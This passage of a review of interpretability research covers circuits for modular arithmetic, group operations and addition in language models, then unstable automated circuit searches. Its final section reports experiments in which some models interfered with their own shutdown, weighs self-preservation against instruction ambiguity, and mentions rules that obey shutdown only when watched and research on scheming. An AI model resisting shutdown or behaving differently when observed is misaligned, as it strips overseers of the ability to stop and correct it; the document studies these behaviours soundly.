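Some of the same researchers make a stronger claim in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), and this claim does conflict with the account of Zhong and colleagues. The researchers downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency, and examined the neurons' inputs, which the network calculates just after attention. In a Clock, these inputs should trace a circle, since attention has already added the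 angles. In both networks, the inputs filled a disc, the shape that averaging produces, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of their variation.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of new networks and compared where their neurons responded most strongly. By a statistical measure of distance, networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention differed by only 0.02, while both differed by about 0.1 from a simpler network that adds the embeddings without attention. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

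A short calculation shows how the disc arises. Suppose a neuron's input is the sum of two waves, one for each number, with the same phase $\phi$. Then

$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi) = (\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

The right-hand side depends on $a$ and $b$ only through the sum of their embeddings, which is where the Pizza starts.

This is compatible with much of what Nanda and colleagues found, because they fitted the neurons' outputs. The same input equals $2\cos(w(a-b)/2)\cos(w(a+b)/2+\phi)$ by another identity, and passing it through ReLU introduces terms such as $\cos(w(a+b)+2\phi)$. The products in the trigonometric identities can therefore appear after ReLU even if attention never multiplies anything. Nanda and colleagues had attributed the calculation to the attention and MLP layers together, so the disc is evidence mainly against the more specific version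 of the Clock, in which attention does the multiplying.

However, the disc doesn't explain all the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. If the MLP used only the sum of the embeddings, gradient symmetricity should be near 100% with ordinary attention too, but it was 33%. This may be because the disc describes the 3,481 actual input pairs, while a gradient describes the effect of moving an embedding slightly away from its learned position. Such a move might change the attention weights, even if the weights make little difference on actual pairs. That would not explain the gap in distance irrelevance, 0.85 against 0.17, because Zhong and colleagues measured it on actual pairs.

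What people conclude from these networks depends on which reading they choose. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents adding angles as a principle the network learned. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes trigonometric identities as the algorithm researchers recovered. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, these descriptions fit the end of the calculation better than its first step.

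### Combining shuffles

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements. The rule must meet a few conditions, such as that every element can be undone. Another group is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Researchers have trained networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same result.

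In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that such networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The simplest useful representation for shuffles assigns each one a single number, +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. Multiplying the signs of two shuffles gives the sign of the result, which leaves 60 candidates for the answer. Larger matrices narrow it further. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

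The proposal fitted some groups much better than others. It explained 95% to 99% of the variance in the logits for addition modulo 113 and 118. It explained 46% to 68% for three networks trained on the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon, and 59% for one trained on the five-card shuffles. All these networks had very low error on new examples, so they did not need to match the proposed formula closely to perform well.

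Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and argued that networks use cosets. A simplified example shows how this could work. Shuffles that send the top card to the same place form a coset, which gives five cosets of 24 shuffles each. If the first shuffle sends the top card to third place, and the second sends the card in third place to fifth, the combined shuffle sends the top card to fifth. That leaves 24 candidates for the combined shuffle, and repeating the step for the other cards identifies it.

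Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both readings had missed part of the structure. One representation of the five-card shuffles uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the weights, they found five evenly spaced vectors that these matrices rearrange just as the shuffles rearrange the cards. The shuffles that send one given vector to another form a coset. So representations and cosets both describe how shuffles act on these vectors.

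The vectors also explain how the network picks the answer. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to one that depends on the second, and applies ReLU. For vectors $\mathbf{b}_1,\dots,\mathbf{b}_5$ of length 1, the formula that Wu and colleagues give for the total simplifies to

$$\text{score}(z) = C - \frac{5}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max(0,\ u_{\sigma(i)} - u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the dot product of $\mathbf{b}_i$ with a fixed vector in the weights, $C$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the rearrangement left after undoing both input shuffles in the candidate answer $z$. If $z$ is right, $\sigma$ leaves every vector in place, so every term in the sum is zero. If $z$ is wrong and the five values of $u_i$ differ, at least one vector moves to a place with a higher $u$, which lowers the score. For example, if the values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a candidate that wrongly swaps two neighbours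 scores 1.25 less than the right answer.

In this account, as in the Pizza algorithm, a sum followed by ReLU produces what an earlier reading had described as multiplication, and no neuron multiplies matrices. McCracken and colleagues say that the coset results refuted the claim that all such networks use the representation algorithm. They go too far if they mean that representations play no part, because the five vectors come from a representation, but the algorithm's multiplication step is doubtful.

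### Comparing explanations by proof

Wu and colleagues did not rely on a better fit to argue for their explanation. They converted explanations into mathematical proofs about how accurate a network is. Their program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and works in three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a lower limit on how far the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
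3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the difference is too small to change the winner, count the pair as correct.

The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A false explanation cannot make the guarantee too high, because step 3 checks it against the real weights. A poor explanation tends to give a weak guarantee or need as much calculation as trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Wu and colleagues therefore judge explanations by how close the guarantee is to the true accuracy and how quickly the program finds the guarantee.

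With their own explanation, the program ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on the five-card shuffles. Using only the earlier explanations, they could not get a useful guarantee in less time than it takes to try every pair.

This is good evidence that the earlier explanations leave out something important, but weaker evidence that they are false, since a more skilful prover might derive stronger guarantees from them. The method also leaves 55% of the networks without a 95% guarantee, and those networks may work differently or may be too noisy for the proof. A guarantee covers only a network's answers, so two explanations that describe different internal steps could in principle lead to equally good guarantees. The method still lets researchers rank explanations without relying on how convincing they find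 them.

### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary rather than modular addition as part of their general training on text. Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of how these models add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalised helix, which combines circles like those in the modular networks with a quantity that grows steadily. Their experiments give strong evidence that the helix affects the models' answers in addition and subtraction. They propose that the models use the Clock algorithm to turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a + b$.

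In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) attribute arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each apply a simple rule. For example, one neuron in layer 30 has two labels, one for answers between 4 and 6 and one for answers that match the digits 005. The neuron raises the logits of "5", "005" and "05" most. The next largest increases are for "948", "891" and "349", which have no obvious connection to either rule, so the labels capture only part of what the neuron does.

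Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. For 36 + 59, they describe one pathway that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit.

Many of these accounts could describe the same process at different stages or levels of detail. Suppose a model's helix includes a circle that repeats every ten numbers. On that circle, 36 and 59 sit at 6 and 9, and adding their angles gives the position of 5. A neuron that responds near that position could reasonably be labeled "the answer ends in 5". Another neuron might read the steadily growing part of the helix and be labeled "the answer is in the 90s". Together the two rules give 95. The helix would then be the representation,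 the heuristics would be the neurons that read it, and the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku would be groups of such neurons. Numbers that end in 5 also form a coset modulo 10, so this process would resemble the template of McCracken and colleagues.

The accounts conflict over whether the model builds a representation of $a + b$ that later neurons share. On the helix account, it does. If the heuristics make up the whole mechanism, many neurons could respond directly to patterns in $a$ and $b$, with no shared representation of the sum. An interchange intervention could distinguish these possibilities. While the model computes 36 + 59, an experimenter would replace the proposed helix for 95 with the one for 97 and leave the representations of 36 and 59 unchanged. If later neurons use a shared sum, those that favour 95 should weaken together and those that favour 97 should strengthen. Neurons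 that respond directly to 36 and 59 should hardly change.

Even a clear result for the shared sum would not show that the model uses the Clock algorithm. A model might build the helix for $a + b$ by averaging, as the Pizza algorithm does, so researchers would also need measurements like those of Zhong and colleagues to distinguish the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study, may use a different method.

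No study seems to have tested all three accounts on one model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether a model uses the same heuristic neurons when a sum is written in symbols, words or computer code. The answer would help settle how widely the heuristic account applies, but deciding between heuristics and a shared sum would still require an experiment on the helix.

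## Circuit searches in pretrained language models

The studies of addition started from a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the weights. For most of what a language model does, researchers have no algorithm to propose, so they search for the circuit automatically. Four studies from 2026 examined such searches, and each found that changing the starting point, method or dataset produced a different circuit. The studies give different explanations for this.

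### A search that avoids its earlier answers

Chen and colleagues drew GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,500 edges and searched it for circuits that solve the indirect object task. Each edge $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$, and the search keeps the edge with probability $\sigma(l_e)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only these numbers, to reduce

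$$F + \alpha S + \beta C + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

The first term rewards circuits that solve the task, the second rewards small ones, and the third rewards circuits whose removal makes the rest of the network fail. The last term, which is new, penalizes reusing edges in $R$, the set of edges from circuits found earlier. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the later terms, and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph.

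The circuits must also work when every other edge is set to zero. Wang and colleagues used a less strict test, in which they set the heads outside their circuit to average values and left the MLPs intact.

The search found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in every test sentence. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. The circuits' components overlap more, by 64.2%, but each circuit uses around 70% of all components, and random sets that large would overlap by about 54%. On eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammatical agreement, pairs of circuits scored at least 91% and shared 5% to 11% of their edges.

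Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times on the indirect object task. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they contained 7,382 distinct edges, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit. This ratio partly reflects the number of runs, because adding a run can shrink the set of shared edges but never enlarge it. Twenty random sets of the same average size would probably cover about 14,300 edges and share none, so the searches concentrate on one part of the network.

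Without the penalty, two searches with different starting values produced circuits that shared 18.5% of their edges, about 12 times the overlap expected by chance. The 4.1% figure is therefore better evidence of how different two working circuits can be than of how much searches normally disagree.

### The edges that recur

The 11 common edges are a tiny fraction of any one circuit, but on their own they solve the task more than 90% of the time. An overlap score counts every edge equally, so it can be low even if two circuits share the edges that contribute most to performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra edges may be noise.

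They then searched the 11 edges for the smallest subset that still worked, and found a chain of three that scores 86.7%:

1. from the input to the first MLP layer;
2. from that layer to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, which supplies the information that the head passes on;
3. from that head to the output.

This head is one of Wang and colleagues' two negative name movers, so in the full network it works against the right answer. The three-edge circuit still gets the right answer from it, and the wiring suggests how. The circuit has no edges into the inputs that determine where the head attends, and with those inputs at zero, the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that makes the names it reads less likely will lower "John" more. If this inference is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, and the head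 contributes something different in the full network.

When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, so the damaged model usually preferred the wrong name. The edges had at first seemed necessary because removing them from the circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. A search barred from using them also found no circuit that scored above 80%.

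Chen and colleagues then split the task by sentence template. In one template the answer comes first ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), and in the other it comes second ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). For each template alone, the search found a sparse, working circuit without any of the three edges. They conclude that the edges had seemed indispensable only because the two templates were treated as one task.

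A simpler explanation is that the split may have made the task easier. "Output the first name" is always right within the first template, and "output the second name" is always right within the second, so neither rule requires detecting which name is repeated. If the new circuits use these rules, they are not alternatives to the old core. Running each circuit on the other template would help to settle this, because a circuit that relies on position should output the wrong name there.

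### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Researchers already knew that language models can compensate for damage. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found contribute more after the name movers are ablated. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues described a similar pattern they called the hydra effect, where a later part of the network makes up for the loss of an attention layer. In both cases, much of the replacement's contribution appears only after the damage.

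By contrast, Chen and colleagues claim that their circuits are all present and active during normal operation. Their main evidence is that each circuit works with the rest of the network switched off, a condition very different from normal operation.

Another of their measurements, however, suggests that the two circuits are not independent mechanisms working side by side. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit reduced the network's accuracy to 46.2%, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Removing the second circuit instead reduced it to 45.8%. If the circuits were independent, each should have been able to perform the task without the other.

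This isn't decisive, because the search selects for circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail, and it may have picked edges that many routes depend on, possibly including the 96 shared edges. A better test would remove only the 1,062 edges found only in the first circuit, then do the reverse. Two independent mechanisms would pass both tests, but a single mechanism padded with interchangeable edges probably would too. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter would also have to change the information carried by the edges unique to one circuit, for example by patching in another name, and check whether the answer changes to match.

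### Whether the search builds the circuit it reports

A mask lists which edges to keep. Optimising it is a kind of training, because the search adjusts thousands of numbers until the output is right. A sceptic may therefore suspect that the search assembles circuits the intact model never uses.

Work on untrained networks shows that this can happen. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) optimised a mask over an image classifier with random weights, leaving the weights unchanged. The resulting subnetwork was as accurate on the ImageNet benchmark as a trained ResNet-34, a standard classifier. Since the weights were random, the solution must have come from the mask.

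Their masks had far more freedom than Chen and colleagues' masks, choosing among millions of individual weights rather than about 32,500 edges. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) provide a closer comparison in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They searched language models for subnetworks that perform linguistic tasks and compared these with small classifiers trained on the models' internal states. The subnetworks did better than the classifiers on pretrained models and worse on random ones. So a mask over a language model is less prone than an added classifier to learn the task by itself, but the risk remains. Choosing between two names is also an easy task, so a few well-chosen edges may be enough for it.

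The three-edge circuit looks like an example of the problem, although Chen and colleagues found it by intersecting circuits and then checking subsets. It solves the task, apparently by making a head behave differently than it does in the full model.

Chen and colleagues have two results that bear on the objection. One comes from ACDC, which doesn't optimise a mask but goes through the edges one at a time and removes any whose ablation barely changes the output. ACDC visits the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order, and changing that order changed the circuit. When activations from other prompts replaced the removed edges, the circuits averaged 353 edges. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, 174 appeared in all of them. Optimisation therefore can't be the only source of disagreement, but the ACDC runs agreed on much more than the masks did.

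The other result comes from Edge Pruning, a second method that optimises a mask. Chen and colleagues ran it with two definitions of success:

| What the circuit must match | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges common to all runs | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 0.064 | 35 of 644 | 320 | 98.65% |
| The model's probabilities for every token | 0.340 | 226 of 787 | 499 | 96.95% |

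Circuits that have to reproduce the model's whole output are much more alike. Chen and colleagues think the stricter target adds edges unrelated to the task, which makes the circuits appear stable. That may be part of the explanation, but having to match thousands of other probabilities, as well as pick the right name, also rules out more circuits that work differently from the model. The result fits the pattern in tiny networks, where stricter criteria also left fewer explanations.

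A direct control would be to run the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with shuffled weights. If the search found equally small and accurate circuits there, the original circuits would be little evidence of what GPT-2 learned. The "random" baseline that Chen and colleagues use randomises the mask's starting values but keeps the trained weights, so it does not provide this control.

They also give a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. It assumes that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more circuits than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. If there are far more, some such pair will also have little overlap.

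The argument is valid under its assumptions, but they are demanding. It shows that two circuits match each other, while their match to the full model is a separate assumption. The proof treats each head and MLP layer as one removable contribution, which gives 156 contributions in GPT-2 small and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. The proof's upper bound on the number of distinguishable sums is at least $2^D$, where $D$ is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits tracked. With two logits and 78 prompts, this bound is at least $2^{156}$, so the proof no longer guarantees that any two circuits match. Whether GPT-2 contains many independent circuits remains an experimental question.

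### Different circuits with a shared core

In a second study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were, to examine when a difference between circuits matters. (Jingcheng Niu also worked on the study by Chen and colleagues.) The model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. The researchers used four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, with three fresh sets of words for each. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

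The circuits seemed specialised when judged by their edges. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (0.385 versus 0.366 in the largest model). Circuits for rare words also worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rare words (92.1% versus 71.7% accuracy in the largest model), probably because the rare-word circuits were larger.

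To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appear in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own band}}$$

Edges that help only their own band would score near 0%, and edges that help all bands equally would score 100%. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, for a score of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. Scores in the other models ranged from 81% to 96%. The edges labelled as specific to one band evidently improved accuracy across bands, a mismatch the paper calls phantom specialization.

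Most of these edges were also unstable, with only 1% to 2% appearing in all three runs for their band. By contrast, in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strictest core and the full circuit. Previous-token heads were overrepresented in the strictest core. In the largest model, that core also included all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction. These two kinds of head form the known mechanism for copying a repeated sequence.

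To check whether the transfer test can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue the model must copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it must ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for the first rule and MLPs for the second. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the added edges had a transfer efficiency of −0.056, so they did not help with the other rule. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. The method can therefore find separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

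A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% but did not repeat the finding that circuits for rare words are larger.

The evidence is good that word frequency doesn't switch these models between mechanisms. The title's "one mechanism" is a stronger claim, because if a model had two parallel mechanisms that each worked for all words, circuits built from either would also pass the transfer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion. They say their results directly support the claim that searches are unstable and subgraphs aren't unique, but are merely consistent with real redundancy in the model.

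Their interchange interventions replaced the residual stream with its state on a prompt from another band. In all but the smallest model, the output then followed that prompt at least 94% of the time. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. They show that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, and give less evidence about how the models find it.

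The shared core is better evidence, and it is also relevant to Chen and colleagues' circuits. In both studies, the full lists of edges vary a great deal, while a smaller set recurs and accounts for much of the performance. Chen and colleagues treat each list as a mechanism, but Bayat Makou and colleagues treat the lists as samples from a class of equivalent descriptions. Their reading fits the removal tests better. In 69 of their 75 cases, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero, so no independent mechanism in the remaining edges took over.

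Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common scoring shortcut hides these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Doing so raised the score of the strictest core by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A list of heads can therefore look like a complete explanation even if the listed connections between them are far from sufficient.

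### Circuits that serve many tasks

Each search above tested whether one task has several circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also tested whether a circuit is specific to one task. They studied six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they ranked the parts of the model by estimated importance and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of its examples.

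They did this with two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on both components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) and neurons (the individual units inside MLP layers).

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: share of each example's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity: extra damage from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

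Component circuits are consistent across examples but barely task-specific. Removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on science questions about as much as removing the science-question circuit does. Neuron circuits are task-specific, except on the indirect object task, where removing the circuit did not affect accuracy. However, most of the neurons in these circuits change from one example to the next.

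For most tasks, removing the component circuit did more harm than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers, so the circuits were not arbitrary. But the circuits for different tasks contained largely the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers, belonged to the circuits for all six tasks.

This could mean that one mechanism has several functions, as with induction heads, or that the tasks use different neurons within the same MLP layers, each of which contains thousands. The neuron results favour the second reading, since the neuron circuits of different tasks barely overlapped, except for two sets of questions from the same benchmark. Li and Subramani have therefore shown that tasks share parts, which is weaker than showing that they share mechanisms.

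In their comparison, the choice of ranking method also affected which components were extracted more than the choice of task did. The two rankings, applied to the same task, produced component circuits with an overlap of just 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average when EAP-IG was used for both.

### Whether one dataset is one task

So far, "the indirect object task" has been defined by what its test sentences have in common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* examines whether a model handles all of those sentences in the same way.

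The study first deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and must say what a particular box contains. The study scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit.

| Llama-3.1-8B circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
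| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well as the separate ones, so its scores did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms. This was visible in its edges, of which 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

The researchers next looked for the same mixing inside single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as the number of people, active or passive voice, and whether the names were words or letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction, and 7 in neither. Four of those 7 were variants of the indirect object task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the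 list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The 7 pairs are the best evidence in any of these studies that one model performs one task by different mechanisms. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. It isn't clear how much of the failure to transfer comes from the search itself. The study counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded a margin for noise, but it estimated that margin by resampling the test prompts, which leaves out the variation between repeated searches that Bayat Makou and colleagues measured. Repeating the search on fresh prompts for each variant, and testing transfer between the repeats, would measure that variation.

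Edge overlap again predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

These results partly support Chen and colleagues' decision to split the indirect object task, since a model may well treat different sentence forms differently. The worry about position remains, because a template in which the answer always comes first still allows a positional rule that would fail on the mixed task. The study's remedy is to group examples by which edges seem important for them and search each group separately. It treats the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by transfer.

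### Which situation each study supports

One function may have several mechanisms, one mechanism several functions, and one network several extracted circuits. The four studies support these possibilities to different degrees:

| Study | Best supported | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Several extracted circuits | Whether the intact model uses them as separate mechanisms |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Several extracted circuits around a shared core | Whether the core contains parallel routes that do the same job |
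| Li and Subramani | Shared components with several functions; circuits that depend on the method | Whether the shared MLP layers do the same thing in each task |
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* | Several mechanisms for one task, in a minority of pairs | How many one-way failures come from the search |

Parts that recur across searches are better evidence of how GPT-2 finds the indirect object than any single circuit is, provided they behave in the circuit as they do in the full model. The three-edge chain recurred in all 20 runs, but it seems to behave differently in the circuit than in the full model.

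## Behaviour and internal states described as goals, beliefs or rules

A label such as "copies names" describes one attention head. People also describe whole models in psychological terms, saying that a model wants to keep running, believes that a square on a board is empty, or is thinking of a spider. These descriptions are also functional readings, and practical decisions depend on them. For example, a developer would respond differently to a model that misread its instructions than to one that understood them and disobeyed.

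### Rules and goals that fit the same outputs

Suppose a model answers 2, 4 and 6 to the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The rule $2n$ fits, and so does

$$2n + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$$

because the added product is zero for all three inputs. The rules first disagree at 4, where one gives 8 and the other gives 14. Anyone can construct a term like this for any finite set of inputs, so no test set leaves only one rule. Few people would take the second rule seriously, but more realistic rivals exploit the same gap. "Obey shutdown requests" and "obey shutdown requests when someone seems to be watching" give the same outputs on every prompt in which someone seems to be watching.

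Goals are harder to infer than rules, because an agent's choices also depend on its beliefs. For example, two models might both weigh outcomes by their probability. During a task, each receives a notice that it is about to be shut down. The notice may be a real request or part of a puzzle that the user wants solved.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the notice is part of a puzzle | 60% | 20% |
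| Value of interfering if it is | +1 | +3 |
| Value of interfering if the request is real | −1 | −0.5 |
| Expected value of interfering | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

Both models interfere. Model A does so because it is confused about what the user wants. Model B is fairly sure that the request is real but doesn't much mind ignoring it. Clearer instructions would not separate them, because each interferes whenever

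$$\frac{P(\text{puzzle})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{\text{gain if puzzle}}{\text{loss if real}} > 1$$

The left-hand side is 1.5 for both models (1.5 × 1 for A and 0.25 × 6 for B). If clearer wording divides the odds of a puzzle by ten, the left-hand side falls to 0.15 for both, and both comply.

### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research reported an experiment in which models solved maths problems until a message told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later tested thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

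The result invites at least three readings. The models may value their own survival, they may be trying to finish the task, or they may be unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to separate these readings in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through a similar set-up 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

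| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown until the notice arrives | 7% |
| Advance warning of a possible shutdown, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clarified instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Clarified instruction, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

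Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediately triggering the shutdown as non-compliance, including looking around briefly or trying to submit answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the 7% is not comparable with its figures. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, across 500 samples each.

The last condition is the best evidence against a general survival drive. A model that wanted to keep running should also resist after finishing its work, and none did. The replacement test is weaker evidence, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran it only with the clarified instruction, when compliance was already 100%. It shows that the instruction outweighs any wish to survive, but it doesn't rule out such a wish. A better test would add the threat of replacement to the second condition, where compliance was 84% and had room to fall.

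The clarified instruction also combined two changes, giving shutdown priority and telling the model to keep asking for the next problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the second because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models that were already trying to comply.

Gemini's written reasoning gives more direct evidence of how it interpreted the notice. Whenever it failed to comply in the second condition, it mentioned a need to finish the task or to avoid losing its progress. In 33% of the non-compliant runs in the first condition and 89% in the second, it also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. As a share of all runs, those that voiced this suspicion fell from about 31% to 14%, while other non-compliant runs fell from about 62% to 2%. The advance warning therefore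 removed nearly all the non-compliance except in runs that voiced this suspicion. This favours Model A over Model B, provided that the reasoning reflects what drove the choice. Gemini itself classified the reasoning, although people checked a sample.

Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions worked less well. Thorstad reports that an instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67% when it was told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Google DeepMind also found Palisade's wording less effective when it tried it in its own set-up. Thorstad cites the Google DeepMind result as a reason not to read much into Palisade's, but Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most after Palisade's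 clarifications.

Palisade's researchers replied that they never claimed to have found a survival drive, and they agree that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour. They also point out that anyone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes almost any behaviour. For the same reason, it matters how hard they had to search for a prompt that produced resistance, and they say they found one on about their second attempt.

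The remaining disagreement is about what the behaviour predicts. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish a task follows exactly the reasoning that safety researchers worry about, because staying on helps with almost any goal. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow version of this reasoning, which lasts only as long as the user's task, from a general tendency that reinforcement learning might instil and that would carry over to new contexts. The descriptions "it wants to finish" and "it preserves itself in order to finish" are compatible, because they predict the same behaviour in every condition above, but both conflict with "it preserves itself whatever its task".

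Another commenter proposed a useful test that replaces the maths task with a goal instilled by fine-tuning, so that the prompt contains no conflicting instructions. One of the researchers expected this to produce more resistance. That result would show that trained goals can override a shutdown request, but the experimenter would still need to offer the shutdown after the goal had been met to test whether survival is a goal in itself.

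### Inferring motives from behaviour

The shutdown dispute is one of many over apparent "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could learn language. They say the earlier work credited animals with too many human traits, relied on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what it was testing. They want research on scheming to avoid these faults.

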